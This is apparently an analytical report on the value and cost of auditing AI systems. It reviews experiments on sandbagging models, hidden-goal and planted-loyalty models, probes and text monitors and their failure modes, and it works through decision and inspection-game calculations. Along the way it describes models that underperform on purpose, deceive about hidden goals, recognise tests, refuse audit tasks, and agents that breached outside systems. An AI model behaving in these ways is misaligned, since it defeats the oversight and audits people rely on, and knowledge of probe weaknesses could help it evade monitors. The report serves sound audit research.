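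Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that screen radiotherapy requests, but no tools. The model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. But when it could only send a network up to 150 queries, it found most kinds of flaw faster. Reading the weights exposed only one of three hidden triggers, even though this is the kind of flaw where it should have the greatest advantage over queries.

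These networks have between 8 and 20 inputs, so a few hundred well-chosen queries can cover much of their behaviour. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to cover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box methods failed to expose a narrow planted loyalty in language models unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, but did not test white-box methods on the same models.

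### A probe that auditors didn't trust

The UK's AISI tested probes in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes.

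One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and concluded that it was the only one of the five models that should be deployed.

The team's probes pointed to the right answer. The team had built them by recording each model's activations after telling it to play an honest or a dishonest character, then training a classifier to tell the two apart. Cedar scored high across many tasks, more consistently than any other model. The team had several reasons to doubt the probes, so it didn't rely on this result.

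One of the probes didn't work on Oak, the other sandbagging model. Its scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked Oak's full ability. The team discovered the problem in advance, when they told Oak to underperform and the probe's scores didn't rise, so they disregarded that probe.

The probes also raised false alarms on sound models. The red team had trained one sound model to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probe. Another sound model scored too high because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. After the game, the researchers found that a larger and more varied set would have removed that false alarm.

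In earlier AISI work, similar probes had performed well, while a text monitor did worse as tasks became harder. In later experiments on larger models and harder tasks, the probes' performance also fell.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained some of them on a single correct answer to a task and checked whether their scores jumped. This method uses a model's weights but doesn't require anyone to interpret them. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one task where it sandbagged, but the team ran out of time before trying it on Oak.

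Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging whether or not they have detected any. An audit is worth less when developers can fix a fault without first identifying it. But this training requires a correct example of the task on which the model underperforms, and the advice firm has no such example for a fault it hasn't identified.

### Clean models that auditors flagged

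In the first phase of the game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three sound ones. Taken at face value, that is a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so a flag would have halved the odds that a model was sandbagging. One of the sound models was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and took its mistakes for sandbagging. The game's rules also rewarded confident accusations, and Taylor and colleagues think the team overstated its suspicions as a result.

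In an easier trial game, the auditing team raised no false alarms on three sound models. The red team had made little effort to mislead the auditors and had not trained odd habits into those models. A commercial model is likely to have some odd habits, so the trial result probably understates *f*.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured both error rates on models trained with data from a real stroke trial. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on 24 flawed models, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the eight clean models. If the advice firm used such an audit and treated any reported problem as a flag, a flag would barely raise *p* from 1%, so the audit would be worth nothing at that level.

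The same reports become useful once someone checks them. In 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, the first problem on the list was the planted flaw. In the clean models, the first problem passed a programmed check on the model in 6 of 24 runs. Suppose that the firm counts a flag only when the first problem passes such a check. The detection rate is then about 94% and the false-alarm rate 25%, and with the standing figures for *L* and *H* the audit is worth about $0.45m. (The error rates come from small clinical models, so this illustrates the value of checking rather than what the firm should expect.)

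The table gives the results as estimates of *s* and *f*. Each model counts once toward the intervals, however many times the researchers audited it, because repeated audits of one model tend to agree.

| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Flaws found | 95% interval for *s* | Clean models flagged | 95% interval for *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | Transcripts, prompts | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
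| Same, first phase | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| Same, second phase | The above, plus training | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs | 24–49% | Not measured | |
| Same | Best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs | 45–70% | Not measured | |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Weights only | 16 of 18 | 67–97% | Unclear | |
| Liu and Yang, stroke models | Queries only | 69 of 72 runs | 80–99% | 21 of 24 runs | 47–100% |
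| Liu and Yang, simulated patients | Calculation tool, with or without weights | 39 of 39 runs | 66–100% | 0 of 21 runs | 0–52% |

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the agent must submit ten guesses whatever it finds. On a clean model all ten would be wrong, so its success rates can't be used to estimate *f*. Nusrat and Nusrat included five healthy networks, but Claude cleared only two of them without the researchers forcing a verdict.

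Small samples are a problem for the best-known result too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% interval for the success rate of about 19% to 99%, and even three in three would give 29% to 100%.

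The audit's value to the advice firm depends heavily on the missing false-alarm rate. At *p* = 1%, an audit that catches 58% of faults has some value only if *f* is below about 29%. If *f* is 5%, the audit is worth $0.48m, slightly less than the assumed price.

By the rule of three, researchers would have to audit about 60 clean models without a false alarm to show that *f* is below 5%. At the 32 person-hours per model that the blue team had in the first phase, this would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. That effort seems reasonable, because every buyer of audits needs this figure.

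### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these detection rates are for deliberately planted flaws, and natural flaws could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely, and internal tools in particular would then do worse than they did in the experiments.

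Natural flaws may also be easier to find. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained models directly to hide their ability, so their written reasoning contained nothing incriminating. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might write that reasoning down. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might also adapt its behaviour to resist the auditors, and that training may unlock a password-protected ability more easily than one a model withholds for its own reasons.

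In AuditBench, the way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since nobody knows which group future models will resemble, the firm should put more weight on the spread between the two success rates than on their average.

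The size of a flaw also affects whether an audit finds it. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw in the stroke models, the smallest reversal of a risk factor. The prompt had told it which three kinds of problem to look for, so a firm that doesn't know what kind of fault its model has should expect a detection rate below 96%.

The firm also needs to know the detection rate among models that have already passed its tests, but models with some of AuditBench's behaviours would have failed those tests. The agent identified one such behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs by chatting with the model. These successes raise the published averages but are worth little to a firm that has already run 500 clean tests.

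The clean models in these experiments may have natural flaws. In the stroke models, 60% of the problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, but most of those were real steps in the models' predictions that were too small to count. Under the study's rules, reporting such a step is a false alarm, although a doctor might want to know about it.

### What the inspection cost contains

An audit's cost, *K*, includes staff time, computing, tools, secure access and delay. Published experiments give staff time in hours. The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours over the two phases, or 48 for each model, excluding the time it spent preparing its methods. It still missed a model that one more training run would probably have exposed, so more hours would have raised the detection rate.

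AI agents need far less time. A query-only audit of a stroke model took a median of 16 minutes. In AuditBench, the agent writes at most 400,000 tokens across 16 runs on one model, which would cost at most $6 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. The larger expense is having people sort through the results. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run on a clean stroke model. If an engineer at $250 an hour spent an hour on each problem, the sorting would cost more than $4,000 per run, though a program could do much of it.

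For the advice firm's agent, an audit might cost the following. Every figure is an assumption.

| Part of *K* | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 600 hours at $250 | $150,000 |
| Computing | Agent runs, repeated tests, some training | $30,000 |
| Tools | Probes and a sparse autoencoder for this model, clean models for comparison | $120,000 |
| Secure access | Contract, protected machines, the provider's staff | $50,000 |
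| Delay | Two weeks at $75,000 a week | $150,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 |

The 600 hours are two and a half times what the blue team had. The extra time is for preparation and the wider range of faults the firm's auditors would have to consider. The tools are expensive because auditors must build them for a particular model.

The cost of delay depends on what the agent does in the meantime. The table covers a firm that postpones a launch and loses two weeks of business. If the agent is instead already in service and stays there, the firm loses no business, but a faulty agent can do damage for two more weeks. With the standing figures, the audit prevents $0.8m of expected losses by catching faults. If those losses would accrue evenly over a year, about $31,000 of them would occur before the result arrived. The total cost would then be about $381,000, and the net gain at *p* = 1% would rise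 from $0.20m to $0.32m.

A black-box audit would avoid most of the cost of tools and secure access, saving perhaps $150,000 of the total. AuditBench's results suggest it would also find at least as many faults, so the firm should normally ask for a good black-box audit first. The best black-box tools require more than a chat window, because the auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or turn off the chat format. The firm may need the provider's permission even for that.

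### The dispute over outside access

The sandbagging game gives some support to the argument by Casper and colleagues (2024) that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because training exposed a model that 160 hours of other work had missed. It gives weaker support to their claim that internal access helps auditors interpret a model, because the probes gave correct results for Cedar but the auditors had no good way of knowing that.

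*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes a newer argument for white-box audits, based on models' ability to recognise tests. It proposes that auditors train probes on the activations that bear on a model's decisions, to predict whether the model is being tested or in real use. If the probes keep doing better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in the two settings.

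Queries may well miss that a model has registered a scenario as artificial. But sound models may register this too, so using it as a test for faults could produce a very high false-alarm rate and stop many good models. The result is more useful for deciding how much to trust a model's clean tests, which the advice firm had to guess.

By contrast, Liu and Yang conclude from their simulated networks that computation and clear instructions mattered, but access to the weights did not. With the default one-sentence instruction and no tools, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to audit or repair a network, mostly on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. A fuller instruction eliminated the refusals. An auditor who compared a white-box method with that first attempt would have credited access to the weights with an improvement that a one-paragraph instruction could produce.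 This is a good reason to require that internal methods first beat well-designed queries, which they mostly failed to do in AuditBench.

The two positions are compatible if access means more than the ability to read activations. A provider could run an auditor's training tests on its own machines and return the scores, without handing over the weights. The auditor would get the kind of access with the best record against sandbagging, with less risk that someone copies the model.

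There is also disagreement about who should do the audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation and finance. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that need internal access, because the information is sensitive, the risks to third parties are high and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could run black-box tests more efficiently. By their rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this work. One advice firm can't support an audit office that large, but it could use any results the office published.

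Stein and colleagues also want developers to commit, before an audit, to how they will respond to particular results. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found signs that the model had recognised tests without writing this down, and Anthropic went on to release the model. To judge whether the audit could have changed that decision, outsiders would need to know what rate of hidden test recognition Anthropic would have considered too high.

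## How the answer changes with error costs and detection rates

Published experiments leave an audit's detection rate uncertain by tens of percentage points, and the advice firm can only estimate how likely a fault is and what a miss would cost. It can still decide with some confidence if no plausible error in these figures would change the decision. To check, the firm takes the standing example at *p* = 1%, where the audit is worth $0.70m and costs $0.5m, and varies one input at a time while holding the others fixed. (All the dollar figures and rates for the firm are still assumptions.)

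| Input | Standing value | The audit is worth its price if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, probability of a fault | 1% | between 0.75% and 6.4% |
| *s*, detection rate | 80% | at least about 60% |
| *f*, false-alarm rate | 5% | at most about 15% |
| *L*, cost of a miss | $100m | between about $75m and $690m |
| *H*, cost of a false alarm | $2m | between about $0.74m and $6.1m |
| *K*, inspection cost | $0.5m | at most $0.70m |

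The audit is still worth buying if the firm is wrong by a factor of three about *f* or *H*, but a 25% fall in any one of *p*, *s* or *L* is enough to make it a bad purchase. The loss the audit prevents by catching faults is the product *psL*, here $0.8m, so small errors in the same direction compound. If *p*, *s* and *L* are each 10% lower than the firm thought, the audit is worth $0.48m and no longer pays, although none of the three errors would be large enough to change the decision by itself.

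Per percentage point, though, the false-alarm rate *f* matters more here than the detection rate *s*. Raising *s* by one point adds *pL*/100, or $10,000, to the audit's value, while lowering *f* by one point adds (1 − *p*)*H*/100, or $19,800. This is because a sound agent is 99 times as likely as a faulty one, while a miss costs only fifty times as much as a false alarm. The order reverses at the decision threshold, so *s* matters more for a firm that would stop its agent if it had no audit.

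### Why higher stakes can make the audit worthless

In the standing example, the audit's value rises with the cost of a miss, *L*, until it peaks at about $1.49m when *L* = $198m. It then falls to $0.88m at *L* = $500m, and the audit is worth nothing once *L* exceeds about $940m.

This is because the firm's best choice without the audit changes when *L* reaches $198m. Below that, the firm would run the agent, so a higher *L* means a larger loss for the audit to prevent. Above it, the firm would stop the agent, and its expected loss would stay at (1 − *p*)*H*, or $1.98m, however large *L* is. The audit can then help only by clearing sound agents, as when *p* is high. But it also clears one faulty agent in five, and the damage those agents do grows with *L*. A clean result lowers *p* to 0.21%, but at *L* = $1bn the expected loss from running the agent would still be $2.1m, compared with $2.0m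 from stopping it.

Doctors make the same decision when they treat a patient without testing, with treatment corresponding to stopping the agent. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the model, which it credits to Pauker and colleagues in 1980. Below one probability of disease the doctor does nothing, above a higher one the doctor treats at once, and a test is useful only between the two. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this model to HIV patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. If a patient's probability of disease is high enough, it would stay above the treatment threshold even after a negative Xpert result, so there is no need to test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill (which corresponds to a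 higher *L*), so a doctor should treat at a lower probability of disease.

The common intuition that higher stakes favour inspection holds when the system becomes more valuable as well as more dangerous, so that *H* rises along with *L*. An agent that manages ten times as much money can do ten times the damage, but it probably also earns more. If *L* were $1bn and *H* $20m, the threshold would stay at 1.96% and the audit would be worth $7.0m, ten times its original value. If only *L* rises, the audit can become less valuable.

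A firm might also refuse to stop the agent unless an audit flags it, perhaps because managers have already promised clients the service. The audit then seems valuable only because the firm has ruled out a better choice. At *L* = $1bn and *H* = $2m, a $0.5m audit reduces the expected loss from $10m to $2.1m, but stopping the agent without an audit would reduce it to $1.98m without spending the $0.5m.

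### Cost of a miss and detection rate together

The next table varies *L* and *s* together, with the other inputs unchanged. Each entry is the value of the audit in millions of dollars, and the audit is worth buying when that value is 0.50 or more.

| *L* | *s* = 40% | *s* = 60% | *s* = 80% | *s* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| $100m | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
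| $200m | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| $500m | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| $1bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |

When the error cost *L* is $50m, even an audit that detects 95% of faults isn't worth its price. At $200m, an audit is worth its price even if it misses most faults, because the firm is almost indifferent between running and stopping, so even weak evidence is useful. The detection rate needed to justify the audit is lowest around this point. It is about 60% at *L* = $100m, 31% at $200m, 86% at $1bn and 98.6% at $10bn.

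A firm with a very large *L* should therefore consider a better audit before it gives up on auditing. At *L* = $1bn, once the audit is good enough to use, each percentage point of *s* is worth $100,000, ten times its value at *L* = $100m.

The best purchase for raising *s* depends on the fault the firm is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to do three audit tasks and varied each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could see. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in the response to a different input, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and more access did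 not always help with kinds of lie absent from the training data. An auditor who proposes to double the price for full access to the model's internals should be able to show that the extra access raises *s* for the fault in question.

### A reversal in measured data

Published measurements also show that the best check depends on how bad a miss is. The main results of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* use a weighted error, with a weight of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. An appendix repeats the comparison with a weight of 1 for misses.

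| Check | Weighted error, misses weighted 5 | Weighted error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text monitor) | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text monitor) | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |

Flash has the lowest error of the three when misses weigh 5 and the highest when they weigh 1. (Only the order within a column means anything, because changing the weights also changes the scale.)

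The comparison between Flash and the probe isn't quite fair. For each weighting, the researchers used validation data to reset the probe's alarm threshold and choose again among its trained versions. With misses weighted 1, the probe's false-alarm rate on harmless security questions fell from 6.7% to 2.0%, and its miss rate on short harmful requests rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. Flash gives a yes-or-no answer, so it had no threshold to reset. Part of the probe's gain therefore comes from being adjustable, which is a real advantage to an operator but differs from having lower error rates to begin with. The error bars in the main comparison are also wide.

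Comparing Flash with Pro avoids the threshold problem, since neither model changed between the two columns. Flash catches more harmful requests and Pro raises fewer false alarms, so Flash ranks higher when misses are weighted heavily, and Pro ranks higher when they are weighted lightly. Only the change in weights can explain this reversal.

An operator can calculate the weights from its own losses. The expected-loss formula weights the miss rate by *pL* and the false-alarm rate by (1 − *p*)*H*. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, weights of 5 and 50 imply that the loss from a miss is about 1,000 times the loss from a false alarm, and weights of 1 and 50 imply about 200 times. These ratios are only approximate for the Gemini figures, which combine several kinds of miss and false alarm. The researchers raised the miss weight from 1 to 5 because the miss rates looked extremely high. That seems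 sensible, but an operator choosing between products should set its weights before it sees the scores, or it may choose weights that favour the product it already likes.

### When the detection rate is itself uncertain

The firm doesn't know that *s* is 80%. Suppose it thinks 60% and 100% are equally likely. The audit is still worth $0.70m because the expected loss from missed faults, *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, changes in a straight line with *s*, so the extra losses at 60% balance the savings at 100%. Only the average of the possible detection rates matters for a single decision about one audit.

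The exception is when the firm could learn more about *s* first and might then decide differently. Analysts call the most this could be worth the expected value of partial perfect information, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the expected gain from learning one input exactly before deciding. In terms of losses:

value of learning *s* = (lowest expected loss if the firm decides now) − (average, over the possible values of *s*, of the lowest expected loss once the firm knows *s*)

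Learning *s* is worth nothing if *s* is either 60% or 100%, because the firm would buy the audit in both cases. Now suppose there is a 75% chance that the audit detects 95% of faults and a 25% chance that it detects only 35%. The average is again 80%, and the expected loss from buying the audit now is $0.799m, including its price. If the firm could learn *s* first, it would buy the audit if *s* were 95%, with an expected loss of $0.649m, and run the agent without it if *s* were 35%, with an expected loss of $1.0m. The weighted average of these losses is $0.737m, so learning *s* is worth about $62,000.

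According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, whether an input is worth learning depends on how uncertain it is, how strongly it affects the result, and how uncertain the decision is. The one-way table shows only where the answer changes, so the firm also has to judge how likely the input is to be on the other side of that point. The *Report of the WHO technical consultation* on preventing respiratory syncytial virus recommends one-way tests to find the influential inputs and value-of-information analysis to estimate what further research is worth.

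The firm should validate an audit method before buying if plausible detection rates lie on both sides of 60% and the validation costs less than it is worth. The $62,000 is a ceiling on that worth, since no realistic validation reveals *s* exactly. The firm could have the auditors examine a single model with a planted flaw. If they miss it, the probability that their audit has the 35% detection rate rises from 25% to 81%, and the firm should not buy it. This trial is worth about $27,000. It would cost $12,000 plus the cost of preparing the model, assuming $250 an hour and the sandbagging game's 48 person-hours per model. With these figures, a second and third test model would add less value than they cost.

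For a developer that plans to audit ten models with the same method, the ceiling is about $620,000, so it can justify a much larger trial. It can't learn *s* by waiting to see how the method performs in use, because at *p* = 1% nearly all audits end in a pass whether *s* is 35% or 95%, and nobody knows at the time which passes were misses.

When the firm relies on two audits by the same uncertain method, the average value of *s* is no longer enough to calculate how often both miss a fault. If *s* is known to be 80% and the audits err independently, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. If *s* is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, both miss it 8% of the time, because a low *s* affects both audits.

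### Faults that both the logs and the audit miss

As with faults that pass every test, the audit's value depends on its detection rate among the faulty agents that the logs missed. Suppose that of every 100 faulty agents, 40 would produce clean-looking logs and the audit would miss 20. If *p* is 1% after clean logs, the audit's value depends on how many of those 20 are also among the 40.

| Audit's misses among the 40 | Detection rate after clean logs | Value of the audit |
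|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0.90m |
| 8 (errors unrelated) | 80% | $0.70m |
| 14 | 65% | $0.55m |
| 20 (all shared) | 50% | $0.40m |

The headline detection rate is 80% in every row. If more than 16 of the 20 misses are shared, the audit isn't worth $0.5m.

For two checks with detection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that both miss a fault is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *ρ*√(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂))

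where *ρ* is the correlation between their results on faulty systems. It is zero in the second row of the table and about 0.61 in the last. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call it a strong assumption to set this correlation to zero, which analysts often do because each study has evaluated only one of the tests. In simulations of medical tests, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* found that a second test generally added less once the model allowed for dependence.

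Shared false alarms have a different effect, which depends on how the firm combines the two checks. Suppose log monitoring and the audit both wrongly flag the same unusual but sound agents. If the firm stops an agent when either check flags it, the overlap helps, because the firm stops fewer sound agents than it would if the checks wrongly flagged different ones. If the firm uses the second check to clear the first one's false alarms, the overlap hurts, because the second check flags those agents too.

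Checks of the same kind tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for accuracy. A firm that already uses one text monitor should therefore expect a second to add less than their separate scores imply, especially if both come from the same developer.

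There is more reason to hope that a probe and a text monitor will miss different things, as the correlations that Cunningham and colleagues measured suggest. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding a text monitor to a probe improved the results even when the text monitor was the weaker of the two, which would be hard to explain if it only repeated the probe's mistakes. Some of a probe's errors have causes that probably don't affect a text monitor. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo can change the activations at that word sharply enough to break a probe that reads a single position, while the model's output remains fluent. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later fixes the problem. More than 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors, according to earlier work the paper cites, so a probe without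 that fix may have a lower detection rate in use than on clean test data.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on lies that can't be detected from the text alone. They used models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it, and asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so a monitor that reads only the denial can't tell which it is. On five of the eight models, the probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%, but on the worst model it reached only 63%. A simpler measure, the probability the model gave to admitting rather than denying the lie, did about as well at the median. A firm whose provider reveals word probabilities might therefore get much of the benefit without access to activations.

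One of these models also shows how a probe and logs can miss the same fault. It steered customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions identified a free user, the model behaved normally, so logs would have contained no steering, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-user role the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal. If auditors had only free-user traffic, running the probe on it would have revealed nothing about this fault that the logs didn't. To find the fault, they would have had to run the model with instructions that identified the user as an enterprise customer.

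### Losses that fall on other people

So far *L* has meant the firm's own loss. If an agent puts clients' savings into a fraudulent product, the clients may bear much of the damage. A firm that counts only its own share can make either of two mistakes.

A firm may inspect too little if it counts only its own losses. Suppose that $60m of the $100m loss would fall on the firm and $40m on its clients. The firm would then value the audit at $0.38m and decline to pay $0.5m for it, although the audit is worth $0.70m to the firm and its clients together. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. If the firm has only $50m to lose, its owners may treat every larger loss as a loss of $50m and value the audit at $0.30m.

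The firm may also run an agent that it ought to stop. If the firm would lose $100m but the total damage would be $1bn, the firm buys the audit and runs the agent after a clean result. Counting everyone's losses, this plan's expected cost is $2.6m, including the audit, while stopping the agent without an audit would cost $1.98m. More inspection doesn't correct the firm's mistake here, because it gives the firm a reason to keep running the agent.

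Outsiders have already suffered losses of this kind. Goyal and colleagues cite OpenAI agents' breaches of Hugging Face's systems and of Australian government websites. They note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the law covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A company that has to compensate outsiders will count their losses in *L*. If it doesn't count them, a regulator can require the audit, but needs its own estimate of *L* to know whether an audit is enough.

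### Expected loss and fixed limits on risk

The calculation still works for catastrophic losses, but it needs inputs that nobody has. At *L* = $10bn, the firm should run the agent only if *p* is below 0.02%. If *p* starts at 1%, an audit must detect at least 98.6% of flawed models before a clean result could justify both running the agent and paying for the audit. To show with 95% confidence that an audit's detection rate is that high, researchers would have to try it on about 217 flawed models without missing any. AuditBench, the largest of the audit experiments described earlier, had 56. If the loss could include many deaths or permanent damage, reasonable people may disagree about *L* by a factor of a thousand, which changes the threshold by almost the same factor.

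The alternative is a fixed limit, such as a rule that nobody may run an agent whose probability of a serious fault exceeds 0.5%. Under this rule, the advice firm at *p* = 1% has to stop its agent unless an audit clears it. A clean result lowers *p* to 0.21%, within the limit. The audit is now worth $1.68m to the firm, more than twice its value without the rule, because the firm would otherwise have to stop the agent and lose $1.98m. If the limit were 0.1%, this audit would be worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave *p* above the limit. The firm would need an audit that detects about 91% of faults.

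If the audit is priced at $0.5m, the rule costs the firm nothing here, since the firm should have bought the audit anyway. At $0.8m, the firm would have preferred to run the agent unaudited, so complying costs it about $0.1m in expectation.

The case for a fixed limit is strongest when the people at risk aren't the people who gain. An expected-loss calculation lets a large enough benefit to the firm outweigh any risk to outsiders, even if nobody asks or compensates them. A fixed limit also doesn't require agreement on *L*, and a firm can't escape it by arguing that withdrawal would be unusually expensive. If the damage is irreversible, no later decision can undo the harm from a bad estimate.

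The argument against a limit is that it ignores *H*. A rule that stops a trading assistant at 0.5% would also stop a medical system at 0.5%, even if patients would die without it. The limit also treats 0.49% and 0.51% as completely different, and it gives a firm already under it no reason to inspect further. It still requires an estimate of *p*. A firm that wants to run its agent can choose a low starting estimate, which outsiders may find harder to challenge than a claim about costs.

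A regulator can set a limit for irreversible harm and harm to outsiders, and let firms use expected loss to make decisions within it. The limit has to reflect how many systems it will cover. If 100 firms each run an agent with a 0.5% probability of a serious fault, and the faults are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one agent is faulty.

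## When the inspected party responds

The calculations so far treat the probability of a fault, *p*, and the detection rate, *s*, as fixed, but both can change when the inspected party reacts. A supplier that expects an audit may take more care, which lowers *p*, or may cut corners where auditors rarely look, which lowers *s*. An AI system can also change if its developer uses a check in training.

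### The inspection game

Suppose the advice firm's contract requires its provider to screen the training data for tampering before every model update. Skipping the screening saves the provider *g* = $1m. The firm can inspect an update for *K* = $0.5m. An inspection catches a skipped screening with probability *s* = 0.8, and the provider then pays a penalty of *D* = $10m. A violation that the firm doesn't catch costs it *L* = $100m. (These are assumptions again, and they leave out false alarms for now.)

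If the firm always inspected, the provider would always do the screening and the inspections would waste money, but if the firm never inspected, the provider would always skip it. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

The provider gains *g* by skipping the screening and expects to pay *sD* times the probability of an inspection. The two amounts are equal when

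probability of inspection = *g* / (*sD*) = 1 / (0.8 × 10) = 12.5%

An inspection costs the firm *K* and prevents an expected loss of *sL* times the probability of a violation. These are equal when

probability of violation = *K* / (*sL*) = 0.5 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.625%

Doubling the penalty to $20m halves the probability of inspection to 6.25% and leaves the probability of a violation at 0.625%. The higher penalty would discourage violations at first. Inspections would then no longer be worth their $0.5m cost, so the firm would inspect less often until skipping the screening was worthwhile again. The violation rate settles where the firm is indifferent about inspecting, and that rate doesn't depend on the penalty.

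Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit this result to Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice. Tsebelis also described the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability. The advice firm would commit this fallacy if it estimated *p* from the provider's good record and then cancelled the inspections that had kept the record good.

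Cheaper or more accurate inspections reduce violations. If *K* fell to $0.25m, the violation rate would halve, although the firm would inspect no more often. False alarms raise the violation rate, to 0.75% at the standard values of *f* = 0.05 and *H* = $2m. This is also the lowest *p* at which a $0.5m audit was worth buying, because both figures are the violation probability at which an inspection just pays for itself.

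The result about penalties also assumes that the inspector doesn't keep the fine. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector keeps it, so a larger fine makes inspection more attractive. If the firm collected the $10m fine, the violation rate would be 0.57%, and a $20m fine would lower it to 0.52%. The effect is small here because the $100m loss matters far more to the firm than the fine does.

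Penalties have a larger effect in the simulations in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025). The simulated populations are small enough for chance to matter, and their members copy more successful peers. High penalties were highly effective at eliminating violations in these simulations. But once nobody breaks the rules, nobody can start again, because there is no violator left to copy. A company can think of breaking a rule by itself, so the result is weak evidence about AI providers.

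The provider may also be able to choose how to break the rules. Suppose an inspection catches 95% of skipped screenings but only 40% of careless ones, and each kind of violation saves the provider $1m. A provider that knows this will screen carelessly, so the relevant *s* is 40%, whatever the average. The equilibrium violation rate is then 1.25%. An inspection that caught 60% of each kind would lower it to 0.83%. If the provider is strategic, the firm should therefore judge an inspection by how often it catches the kind of violation it is worst at catching.

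### Committing to inspect

In equilibrium, the firm's expected loss is $0.625m per update. If the firm never inspected and the provider's behaviour didn't change, the expected loss would be the same, because inspections cost an average of $62,500 and prevent the same amount in losses.

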